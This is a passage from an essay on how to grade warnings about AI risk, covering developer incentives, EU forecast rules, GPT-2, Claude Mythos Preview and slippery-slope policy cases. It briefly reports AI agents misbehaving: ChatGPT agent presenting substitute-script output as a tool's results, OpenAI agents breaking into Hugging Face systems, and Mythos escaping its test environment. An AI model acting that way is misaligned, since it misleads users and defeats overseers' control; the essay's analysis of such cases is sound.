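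This is a strong case for the safeguards, and it would be just as strong if the predictions behind them had been poor. The harm a mistake would cause justifies acting early, so an assessor can learn little from early action about how well the company forecasts.

### Marketing and understatement

Critics doubt the developers' motives for different reasons. According to a June 2026 report in Daily Sabah, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, thought the two companies' talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing"; both had just filed preliminary papers for share sales. These remarks were about warnings that AI might soon improve itself, but the same suspicion applies when a developer assigns its model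 a high risk level, because saying a model is too dangerous to release without special safeguards also implies that it is very capable.

OpenAI's response to the August finding on Astra is some evidence against the charge that the announcement was an advertisement, because it slowed the company's own work. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing on top of the work being monitored. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Not all of these steps can be attributed to the prediction, though, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken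 into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

How much a classification hurts a company also depends on what it stops the company from doing. In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe for public release. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was at that level. It had judged its safeguards sufficient and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). If a company can sell a model the same week it announces that the model has reached the highest level, it has less reason to hide the rating and more reason to mention it.

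The system cards, on the other hand, include results that a company would have left out if it only wanted to look powerful. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. It also disclosed that ChatGPT agent, unable to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

Developers are accused of understating their models' capabilities because a higher level brings duties, so a developer gains by judging its model to be just below it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accuses Anthropic of downplaying the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus and mentioning existential risk only briefly. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals.

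The two charges are compatible, because a company selling shares can gain both by playing up how capable its models are and by playing down how much harm they might do. Both incentives apply to Anthropic's research threshold, since AI that doubles the pace of research is a hazard under the safety policy and attractive to investors. The filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met also set a price range for shares that would raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Under the proposed structure, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six co-founders would control 50.1% of the votes. Sam McCandlish, one of the co-founders, is also the responsible scaling officer, so both people who decide whether Anthropic has met a threshold are founders with a great deal at stake in the sale.

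A prospectus has an advantage over a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. The company therefore has reason to disclose a real threshold crossing promptly and not to invent one. The risk of a lawsuit gives less protection against a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### The estimates Europe asks for

The EU now asks developers for the dates and probabilities that were missing from all five predictions. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter tells signatories to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must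 include their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

Under that measure, OpenAI would have had to give probabilities and dates in June 2025, such as a 50% chance of reaching High by September 2025 and a 90% chance by June 2026, rather than say only that "upcoming" models would reach it. If the classification of ChatGPT agent counts as reaching the tier, those two forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.01. After a few years, a regulator would have a record of such forecasts to judge the company's calibration.

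Precautionary labels also complicate this measure. A company that treats a model as High without knowing whether it is High may or may not have "reached" that tier. If it has, its next estimate is for Critical, but otherwise the estimate is still for High, and the date could be years earlier. Signatories also define their own tiers, so a company can change whether an estimate comes true by rewriting the tier. A regulator could deal with most of this by asking for both the date the company expects to apply the next set of safeguards and the date it expects to have demonstrated the capability.

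The public may see little of the result. Signatories must show the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks, but they only have to publish summaries, and only when the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. So the AI Office is much better placed than the public to check whether the predictions were right.

The code also allows, but does not require, signatories to use forecasts and surveys produced jointly with other developers, and talks in March 2026 covered pooling forecasts across the industry. Pooling would let each company contribute without revealing its own release schedule, and it would reduce the influence of any one company's motives. Pooling works badly if the companies' tiers differ, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds do, because the average would combine answers to different questions.

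A pooled average can also mislead about when the first company will pass a capability tier, which is the date that matters most to the public. Suppose three developers put their chances of passing an agreed tier within a year at 20%, 40% and 60%. The average is 40%, but the chance that at least one passes is 81% if their progress is independent (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4), and 60% even if the slower companies could succeed only when the fastest did. A regulator preparing for the first such model would need the separate forecasts, or a joint forecast of the earliest date.

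## What does it show when a predicted danger does not appear?

In all five cases in the previous section, the developer later announced something that matched its warning. Many other warnings about AI have not come true so far, and critics count them as failures. Whether the critics are right depends on why the predicted dangers have not appeared.

### Four reasons for a non-event

Suppose a forecaster warns that next year's models will let criminals automate computer break-ins, and the year passes without any. If the models lack the ability and never gain it, the forecaster was wrong. If they gain it later, the forecaster was early. The forecaster may also have been right about what the models could do. Perhaps no criminal used the ability, or the warning led developers to restrict access and companies to repair their systems in time.

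| Why nothing happened | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The capability never came | Thorough tests with safeguards off find no progress over several generations of models |
| It has not come yet | Models fail the same tests, but scores rise from one generation to the next |
| It came but nobody used it | A freely available model passes the tests, and investigators who could spot misuse find none |
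| Safeguards prevented the harm | A model passes the tests, its developer can document blocked attempts, and harm appears where the safeguards are missing |

Capability tests can separate the first two explanations from the last two. They are much worse at distinguishing a capability that will never appear from one that has not appeared yet, because models of several increasing sizes can score no better than guessing before a larger one acquires the skill. More than one explanation can also apply at once. For example, a model might be just good enough to interest a few criminals, and the safeguards might then stop them.

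A lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred when investigators were more likely to notice misuse. If they had a 30% chance of noticing any misuse that occurred, finding none would be only 1.4 times as likely when there was no misuse as when there was some (1/0.7). With a 90% chance, it would be 10 times as likely (1/0.1).

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given a few tries, GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent text, and about half its samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and said it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

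OpenAI gave no probability or deadline for any of this. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about when to publish such work. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which urged the company to publish the model, used the firmer phrase "too dangerous to release" when describing the media coverage. IEEE Spectrum thought the media's reaction was overblown.

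OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages, the company and its partners studied whether the model could be used to cause harm and whether anyone was using it that way.

Researchers found some evidence that GPT-2 could be used for propaganda. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies.

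When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code, documentation or actual cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) doubted that the monitoring was reliable, because it focused on online communities and could easily miss private plans or state-backed groups.

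Finding GPT-2's text online would have been hard too. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of it. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a thousand on a forum came from GPT-2, only about one in 54 flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

"Not yet" and "nobody used it" fit this evidence best of the four explanations. Readers believed GPT-2's articles, but someone had to sift the output, which reduced the work saved compared with writing the articles by hand. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

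Withholding GPT-2 is a weaker explanation for any absence of harm. OpenAI's warning did influence other developers, since Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also kept back their largest models. But more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August, and larger models were public by November, when OpenAI released the full version. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Anyone could download GPT-2 after that, so withholding it can't explain any later absence of harm.

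Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it announced GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled "very confident claims" in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), though the wording of the 2019 post was hedged. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Clark compares forecasting AI to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. That is a plausible account of GPT-2, but it doesn't make the warning a good prediction, because an undated claim that people will misuse text generators some day was very unlikely to prove false.

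OpenAI's view of the episode also changed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that the company called its approach to GPT-2 "outsized caution" and explained it as practice for a sudden leap to human-level AI. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap. He also objected that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to act before a danger was certain.

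The 2019 post mostly supports Brundage, because the harms it lists are fake news, spam and impersonation, and it never mentions a leap. OpenAI's description is partly right, since the company did hope to set an example for later, more powerful models. On either account, the decision was at most unnecessary caution, not a failed forecast. Judging whether the caution was unnecessary requires weighing a nine-month delay against the harm OpenAI thought possible in February, which it did not quantify.

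### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes this as a repeat of the GPT-2 decision, but with real evidence, since the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

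As reported, Anthropic described what Mythos could already do and, as a precaution, did not let everyone use it. That decision rests on an unstated prediction that attackers would do serious damage if anyone could use the model. The press accounts give no probability or date for that damage, and Anthropic's decision prevented the condition from being met. A year without attacks that used Mythos would therefore be no evidence for or against the prediction.

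The claim about ability is easier to check, because the people who maintain the software can confirm or reject each reported flaw. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus suspected that the danger was smaller than it sounded, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. Marcus still credited Anthropic with restraint and worried that rivals such as OpenAI would show less. That autumn OpenAI also let only a small group use its Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities, which was good for safety but removed one chance to see what happens without restrictions.

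Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* asked within weeks whether Anthropic had raised a false alarm. It suggested that marketing could explain Anthropic's emphasis on vulnerabilities better than it could explain the company's disclosure that the model had escaped its test environment and publicised how it did so. Neither point bears on how much damage an unrestricted release would have done.

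### "It might happen now"

People complain most about repeated warnings. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2024) responds to critics who said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, then 10^25, and that since nothing had gone wrong, nobody should listen to them any more.

Alexander compares the advocates to a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction each time it doesn't.

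The argument depends on the danger growing at each step. Alexander's counterexample is Penny Panic, a character who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. By contrast, a drug does become toxic at some dose, and Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in 2500.

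People who make this complaint also treat rules as forecasts. Alexander's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Alexander puts its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but it was 10^26 in the final text. The bill would have required developers to test models above either threshold, but it did not predict that those models would be dangerous, so a series of safe results would not have refuted it.

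Critics of the argument reply that any forecaster could use it as an excuse. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his coauthors want the theory to predict something about today's models that could turn out false, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They say the theory's defenders have declared every new result compatible with it. Their demand is reasonable, although they have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

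### What a safe step should change

Suppose Clara gives a 40% chance that no increase in compute will ever produce a certain dangerous capability. She divides the other 60% equally among the next six tenfold increases in training compute, at 10% each. Two of these increases pass, and careful tests find nothing. That rules out 20 of her original 100 percentage points, and she has to rescale the 80 that are left:

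never = 40/80 = 50%

next step = 10/80 = 12.5%

Clara now thinks the danger is less likely ever to come, but more likely to come with the next model. Her total estimate has fallen from 60% to 50%, but is now spread over fewer steps. A commenter on Alexander's essay compared this to waiting for a late bus, where the chance that it arrives in the next minute can rise while the chance that it arrives at all falls.

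Dan, by contrast, says at every step that the capability has a 50% chance of appearing. The table shows how a listener who trusted Clara and Dan equally at first adjusts that trust according to how likely each had said the results were.

| Safe steps so far | Clara: "never" | Clara: risk at next step | Listener's trust in Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 11% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 24% |
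| 3 | 57% | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 4% |

Clara gave two safe steps in a row an 80% chance and Dan gave them 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so after two safe steps the evidence favours her by 3.2 to 1. Dan's Brier score is 0.25 at every step, while Clara's is between 0.01 and 0.04.

Clara also loses some credibility. The evidence favors Ed, who always said "never", over her by 1.25 to 1 after two safe steps and by 2.5 to 1 after six. Alexander's figures show the same slow loss. If a listener starts out undecided between a theory that gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step and one that gives none, three safe steps lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. So someone who repeats a low-probability warning hasn't made a string of failed predictions, but each safe step counts slightly against the warning.

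Clara's forecast also answers the reader who asked about the drug, because it ends after six steps. If all six are safe, it implies that the danger isn't coming. She could avoid this conclusion by adding a new step to the end of her list whenever one passed, so that she always gave the next step a 10% chance of danger. It would then take 22 safe steps for the evidence to favour Ed by 10 to 1, which is more than 40 years if compute grows tenfold every two years. The objection is therefore right about forecasters who never commit to a full schedule, but Alexander's argument protects those who do until their schedule ends.

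Clara's calculation treats a tenfold increase in compute as a clear step, like a larger dose. One commenter noted that the right scale for AI isn't obvious, since a forecaster could also count years or training data. The calculation works the same way whichever measure the forecaster picks. Algorithms also improve, so ten times the compute can mean much more than ten times the effective compute. Clara should choose her measure before the first result comes in, so that she can't switch later to whichever one makes her forecast look best.

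The calculation also assumes that the capability was absent at every step where testers did not find it. Suppose instead that testers had a 50% chance of missing the capability when it arrived, and would not find it later if they did. After two steps with nothing found, Clara should give an 11% chance that the capability is already here, 11% that it will arrive at the next step and 44% that it will never arrive. If better tests had also found nothing, they would have weakened the warning more, which gives sceptics a reason to want them.

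### Warnings that change their own outcome

In the 1990s, programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent years repairing it, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Programmers had better evidence about the warning than this outcome, because they could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and see what failed. Some people concluded from the outcome that the warning had been hype.

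When people act on a warning, the chance of harm mixes two different cases:

P(harm) = s·h1 + (1 − s)·h0

Suppose there is an 80% chance that people adopt the safeguards, a 5% chance of harm if they do, and a 40% chance of harm if they don't. The overall chance of harm is then 12%. A forecaster who publishes only the 40% figure will look like an alarmist after a year without harm, but publishing only the 12% figure hides the reason for acting. If the forecaster publishes both the 5% and 40% forecasts, and people adopt the safeguards, a year without harm gives the 5% forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. The 40% forecast can't be scored, because it applied only if people didn't adopt the safeguards.

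Forecasters can also say that their warning prevented the danger, even if they were wrong. To support that claim, they need evidence of what the safeguards stopped. For Mythos, that might be a list of serious flaws that the vetted organisations repaired, along with signs that attackers were exploiting the same flaws in systems whose owners hadn't installed the repairs. The list alone would show that the model was useful to defenders, but not that anyone would have attacked.

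A warning can have the opposite effect too, if news that a model finds flaws cheaply prompts criminals to try one.

Capability forecasts avoid much of this trouble. Restricting who can use a model doesn't change how it performs in a test with its safeguards off, so the test can still show whether the forecast was right. But a developer may also respond to a warning by postponing a training run or removing some biology papers from the training data, which may delay the capability or prevent it. Forecasters therefore have to state what they assumed about both responses.

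### Making a warning gradable

Nobody can score a warning or a dismissal that doesn't state a probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for calling extinction from AI a "distant possibility", because a reader can't tell whether that means 1%, 5% or 33%. Alexander's own figure of 33% is clear, but it has no deadline, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened. An assessor can test it only against nearer events that it implies are more or less likely. Barnett and colleagues asked Yudkowsky and Soares for something similar.

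A warning needs a deadline, which can be a date or, as with Clara, a number of steps. Without one, the forecaster can always claim that the danger is still coming. The forecaster also needs to specify the model scale and tools the warning applies to, and what they expect to happen if nobody adds safeguards.

In February 2019, OpenAI could have stated its GPT-2 warning as two conditional forecasts. It might have given a 10% chance that researchers would document a spam or disinformation campaign using the model by November if it published the full model at once, and a 4% chance if it released the model in stages. It did release the model in stages and reported no such campaign, so the 4% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.0016 and the 10% forecast would have gone unscored. One good score on an unlikely event is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. But critics in 2019 could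 have argued about whether the 10% was too high, and whether a difference of six percentage points justified a nine-month delay.

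## How have slippery-slope predictions about policy been checked afterwards?

People argued over conditional warnings long before AI, so both sides of the AI debate cite old alarms as precedents. Opponents of a new law often concede that it would do little harm by itself, but say it will lead to a worse one. Some of these predictions are now decades old, so researchers have been able to see what followed.

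### Two kinds of slope

A slippery-slope prediction links a first step, A, to a later and worse step, B. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which adopting A materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B. This definition applies whether courts or legislators take the later step, and whether it comes gradually or all at once.

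That is the empirical version. The logical version holds that anyone who accepts A has no good reason to reject B. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a review in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, gives an example from John Keown, an opponent of euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life on request must have judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing a patient who is unable to ask. Someone could reply that the request is part of the justification. Statistics about what doctors went on to do can test the empirical version, but they wouldn't settle this dispute.

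The empirical version compares two probabilities:

effect of A = P(B if A) − P(B if not A)

Suppose opponents of policy A warn that it will lead to policy B. Forty states adopt A, and 12 of them later adopt B. Another 40 states reject A, and eight of those adopt B anyway. The chance of B is 30% with A and 20% without it, so the estimated effect of A is ten percentage points. Opponents could point to 12 states where their warning came true, but about eight of the 12 would probably have adopted B without A. Even ten points may be too high, because states that favored A may have favored B all along.

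### How one step can lead to another

One of the mechanisms Volokh describes works without anybody changing their mind. In Volokh's example, a city is considering police cameras on street lamps, with recordings wiped every day. A later step would be to keep the recordings permanently and run face-recognition software on them. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras with these limits and 60% want full surveillance, but 30% of the people in the last two groups think that installing cameras costs too much.

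| Preference | Share of voters | Would vote for limited cameras | Would vote for full surveillance at the start | Would vote for full surveillance once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Limited cameras | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Full surveillance | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Someone might predict that a city's voters would reject full surveillance at first but approve it once the city had bought cameras for limited use, because cost would no longer be an objection. Voters who wanted only limited use would have helped make this possible by voting for the cameras. A pollster could test the prediction before the first vote by asking people what they would support if the cameras were already in place.

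A law can also change people's attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialled. About twenty years later, Americans debated similar tracking of email and web addresses. Volokh observes that both sides mostly accepted the telephone ruling as correct and argued over whether the internet was similar enough. Accepting a ruling in this way can be a reasonable shortcut for people who have no time to study the question and think judges are usually right.

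*Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford that produced a small version of this effect. Participants decided whether a region had enough species of wild animal to deserve protected status. Many who had said no changed their answer when they learned that a region with a similar number had received it. The researchers accept that moral questions are different, because counting can't measure how similar two policies are.

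In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, which required a waiting period for handgun purchases. Charles Schumer, then a House member, declared that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken, and one newspaper hoped for higher fees and tighter monitoring of gun dealers. Volokh, in *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, explains that a defeat can create political momentum against a lobby because legislators can only guess how many votes it controls, and they lower their guess when it loses. But Volokh adds that, in retrospect, this effect doesn't seem to have operated in this case. Supporters and opponents of gun control both had a plausible mechanism but overestimated its effect.

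### Assisted dying

Opponents of legal euthanasia have predicted that doctors will start killing patients who haven't asked to die, that vulnerable people will die in disproportionate numbers, and that the practice will spread beyond the cases legislators allowed. The evidence differs for each prediction.

Since 1990, Dutch researchers have measured how often doctors end a patient's life without an explicit request. About every five years, they sample deaths and ask the doctors involved what medical decisions came beforehand. The letter *End-of-Life decisions in the Netherlands over 25 years* (van der Heide and van Delden, 2017) reported the 2015 results. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, doctors had ended a life without an explicit request in 0.3% of all deaths, down from 0.8% in 1990. Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management* describes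 the 2021 round, in which doctors gave a drug to hasten death in 5.7% of deaths. Euthanasia accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that and assisted suicide for 0.1, which again leaves about 0.3 for deaths without an explicit request.

If the prediction had been right, the share of deaths in which doctors ended a patient's life without a request should have risen, but it fell by more than half. The main reason to doubt this fall is that doctors classify their own actions. BioEdge mentions that some may be using continuous deep sedation instead, which rose from 8% of deaths in 2005 to 23% in 2021. In 1% of deaths in 2021, doctors had given more morphine than the symptoms required but classed it as symptom control. That is about three times the share recorded as ending life without a request, so a fairly small change in how doctors label their decisions could hide a rise or exaggerate a fall.

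There is also no true "before" measurement, because Dutch courts began to tolerate euthanasia under certain conditions in the 1980s, years before the first survey and long before the law took effect in 2002. Researchers could compare the Netherlands with countries that never allowed euthanasia, and *International changes in end-of-life practices over time* found 22 comparable surveys from various countries. But those surveys don't fully separate legal from illegal practices. For example, they don't show whether doctors chose a dose of opiates to relieve symptoms or to cause death.

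Euthanasia deaths in the Netherlands have clearly increased. *Euthanasia in Dementia* gives 1,882 reported cases in 2002, or 1.3% of deaths, and 1,923 in 2006, or 1.4%. NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 6% of deaths. In 2003 Paul van der Maas, who had worked on three official evaluations, told the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* that the Netherlands was not on a slippery slope, because the numbers had levelled off when the researchers had expected some growth. A prediction of growth would therefore have seemed wrong if checked in 2006 but right if checked in 2025.

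Growth in the number of euthanasia cases is not necessarily the harm that was predicted. Dutch review committees found that doctors had broken the rules in 44 of the 42,396 cases reported between 2017 and 2022. But the committees have gradually given more weight to the patient's own experience of suffering. After the first prosecution of a doctor under the law, the Supreme Court also gave doctors some room to interpret requests that patients had written before they developed advanced dementia. Someone who thinks the original limits were right will see these changes as a slippery slope, but just over half of Dutch people surveyed for the latest official evaluation thought that people with advanced dementia or a mental illness should be able to qualify for euthanasia.

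Nobody has established why the numbers rose. In a 2024 motion to the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Bikker c.s*, Bikker complained that neither the annual reports nor the official evaluation explained the rise. Penney Lewis, a professor of medical law quoted by BioEdge, had expected an increase as doctors grew more confident and more patients asked. Agnes van der Heide, who co-wrote the 2017 letter, worried that people may feel more inclined to ask once assisted dying becomes normal. Both remarks describe the attitude mechanism, but public attitudes have not all moved the same way. The share of Dutch people who thought that family members should be allowed to help with a suicide fell from 46% in 2016 to 26% in 2022.

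Belgium also legalised euthanasia in 2002, and its Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 4,486 cases in 2025, or 4% of deaths. Oregon has allowed assisted suicide since 1997 and had only 292 cases in its first decade, according to Vastag's *No Slippery Slope*. The number of cases after legalisation can therefore vary widely with the law and the country.

The prediction about vulnerable people has had the most direct test. In *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands*, Battin, van der Heide and colleagues (2007) compared the people who received help to die with the general population in each place. Patient Care Online reports that they found a higher rate of assisted dying in only one of the ten vulnerable groups they examined, people with AIDS. Those who died this way tended to be better educated and better off than average. The researchers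 found no cases outside the law in Oregon, and no sign that vulnerable groups were overrepresented in such cases in the Netherlands.

Finlay, in *Legal Physician-Assisted Suicide in Oregon and The Netherlands*, objects that race, gender and income don't capture vulnerability, because the wish for an assisted death comes from other factors, including emotional ones. This is a fair objection, since a wealthy, well-educated patient can be depressed or feel like a burden, and a comparison of group rates would miss this. But critics had predicted disproportionate deaths among groups such as the poor and the very old, and the study is good evidence against that claim.

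Canada has widened its rules on assisted dying. The 2016 law covered only people approaching a natural death. After a court ruling in 2019, Parliament extended it to people with serious conditions that were not going to kill them soon. Parliament also approved an extension to people whose only condition is a mental illness, but in 2024 postponed this until March 2027. Joyce, in *The slippery-slope fallacy fallacy*, argues that the result goes far beyond anything the public or Parliament discussed before the first law. She blames test cases, in which judges rule on one sympathetic person's circumstances and legislators then write a rule that covers many other people. She also points to reports that medical staff have suggested assisted death to patients who hadn't asked for it.

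*Disability-based arguments against assisted dying laws* gives the opposite reading, citing studies from the Netherlands, Belgium, Oregon and Switzerland that found no disproportionate effect on disabled people. It acknowledges that by 2022 there was little evidence from Canada, and none specifically about disabled people. Both readings could be correct, since Joyce mostly discusses who is eligible and the studies measured who died. The prediction that eligibility would widen came true within five years, but the one about disabled Canadians had not yet been properly tested.

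Canada's 2016 law is unlikely to have caused the later widening of access to assisted dying. In 2015 the Supreme Court had struck down the ban on assisted dying for adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition, whether or not it was terminal. If Parliament had done nothing, this wider rule would have applied from the start, so the 2016 law probably delayed the widening, and any slippery slope began with the court's ruling. Oregon's law, which voters approved in a ballot, still requires a terminal illness.

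### Tobacco, alcohol and food

In 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, with no logos or brand colours. Tobacco companies and their allies had predicted that governments would do the same to alcohol and fast food. By 2025 more than 20 countries had adopted plain packaging for tobacco, and none had required it for alcohol or food. Israel and Denmark had extended it to e-cigarettes. This fits the experiment on similarity, because e-cigarettes are the product most like tobacco.

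The prediction failed even though Volokh's first mechanism was present. Australia defended its law at the World Trade Organization and won in 2018, then again on appeal in 2020, so a government that wanted to strip the branding from beer would face less legal risk than Australia did. Lower legal risk evidently wasn't enough without political demand. Chile did restrict food packaging in 2016, putting black warning labels on foods high in sugar, salt or fat and banning cartoon characters from their packets, but it hadn't taken the first step of requiring plain packaging for tobacco. Companies can still say that alcohol will be next, since their warning had no deadline.

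A similar warning concerned trans fats, industrial fats that raise the risk of heart disease. The bioethicist David Resnik summed it up in 2010 as "today trans fats, tomorrow hot dogs". US regulators removed the main source of artificial trans fats from the food supply in 2018, and hot dogs remain on sale.

Smoking restrictions in Princeton, New Jersey, did expand despite an official assurance that they wouldn't. Volokh closes his article with two newspaper passages about the case. In 1993, the vice chairwoman of the local health commission denied that there was any slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and said the commission only wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns.

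The two passages don't show that the rules on machines led to the ban. California had banned smoking in restaurants and bars statewide by 1998, so Princeton may have joined a wider trend driven by evidence about second-hand smoke. Many people would also now consider the ban a reform. *Slippery Slope Arguments* uses the acceptance of smoking bans as an example of attitudes shifting step by step, and notes that such shifts are sometimes for the better.

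### British gun law

Olson and Kopel (1999), two American critics of gun control, traced British law from 1900, when anyone could buy and carry almost any gun, to the near-prohibition of the 1990s. They looked for the conditions that made each step toward prohibition easier.

The first step was the Pistols Act of 1903. It banned sales to minors and felons and required other buyers to get a licence, which the post office sold to anyone who paid the fee. People who meant to keep the pistol at home didn't need a licence. The law defined a pistol as having a barrel of nine inches or less, so pistols with slightly longer barrels soon became popular. Parliament introduced real licensing for rifles and handguns after the First World War and tightened it in the 1930s. In the 1960s, after criminals with pistols murdered three policemen, it added a mild licence for shotguns, partly to deflect calls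 to bring back the death penalty. Police later began refusing more applications at their discretion, without any change in the statute, and self-defence stopped counting as a good reason to own a gun. Parliament banned almost all handguns in 1997, the year after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane.

Britain banned handguns in 1997, 94 years after the Pistols Act 1903. Olson and Kopel argue that the 1903 Act mattered because gun owners who accepted it also accepted that Parliament could set the terms of ownership. But their history includes other causes, such as fear of revolution, hostility to immigrants and a press that sensationalised crime. Parliament had also considered and rejected gun controls in 1883 and 1895, so the pressure for controls was older than the Act.

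Over such a long period, B becomes likely whether or not A contributes to it. Suppose that each decade has a one-in-five chance of a notorious crime leading to a major new gun law, whatever laws already exist. The chance of at least one such law is then 67% over five decades and 87% over nine. A 1997 law that matches a 1903 warning is therefore weak evidence that A led to B.

Records created by a policy's first step provide better evidence. Volokh notes that governments in England, New York City and Australia registered guns and later confiscated some of them. He thinks registration probably made the confiscations easier, but says nobody can be sure it helped cause them. In Canberra in 1997, officials knew that 174 registered guns that had become illegal were still missing, and the registry began tracking them down. The register clearly made the ban easier to enforce, but this doesn't show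 that legislators passed the ban because of it.

Olson and Kopel chose Britain because it "did slide all the way down", so their study can't show how often gun licensing leads to prohibition. Germany and Finland have licensed gun owners for decades and still let them own handguns. Olson and Kopel describe the "destruction" of a right, but many people in Britain regard the handgun ban as a sensible response to Dunblane.

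### Counting the warnings that failed

Volokh originally wanted to fill his article with real cases, but gave up because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. He later asked readers of his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, for cases in which opponents of a measure predicted a particular bad result, supporters assured the public that it wouldn't happen, and it happened anyway, preferably within 50 years. He wanted exact quotations and citations.

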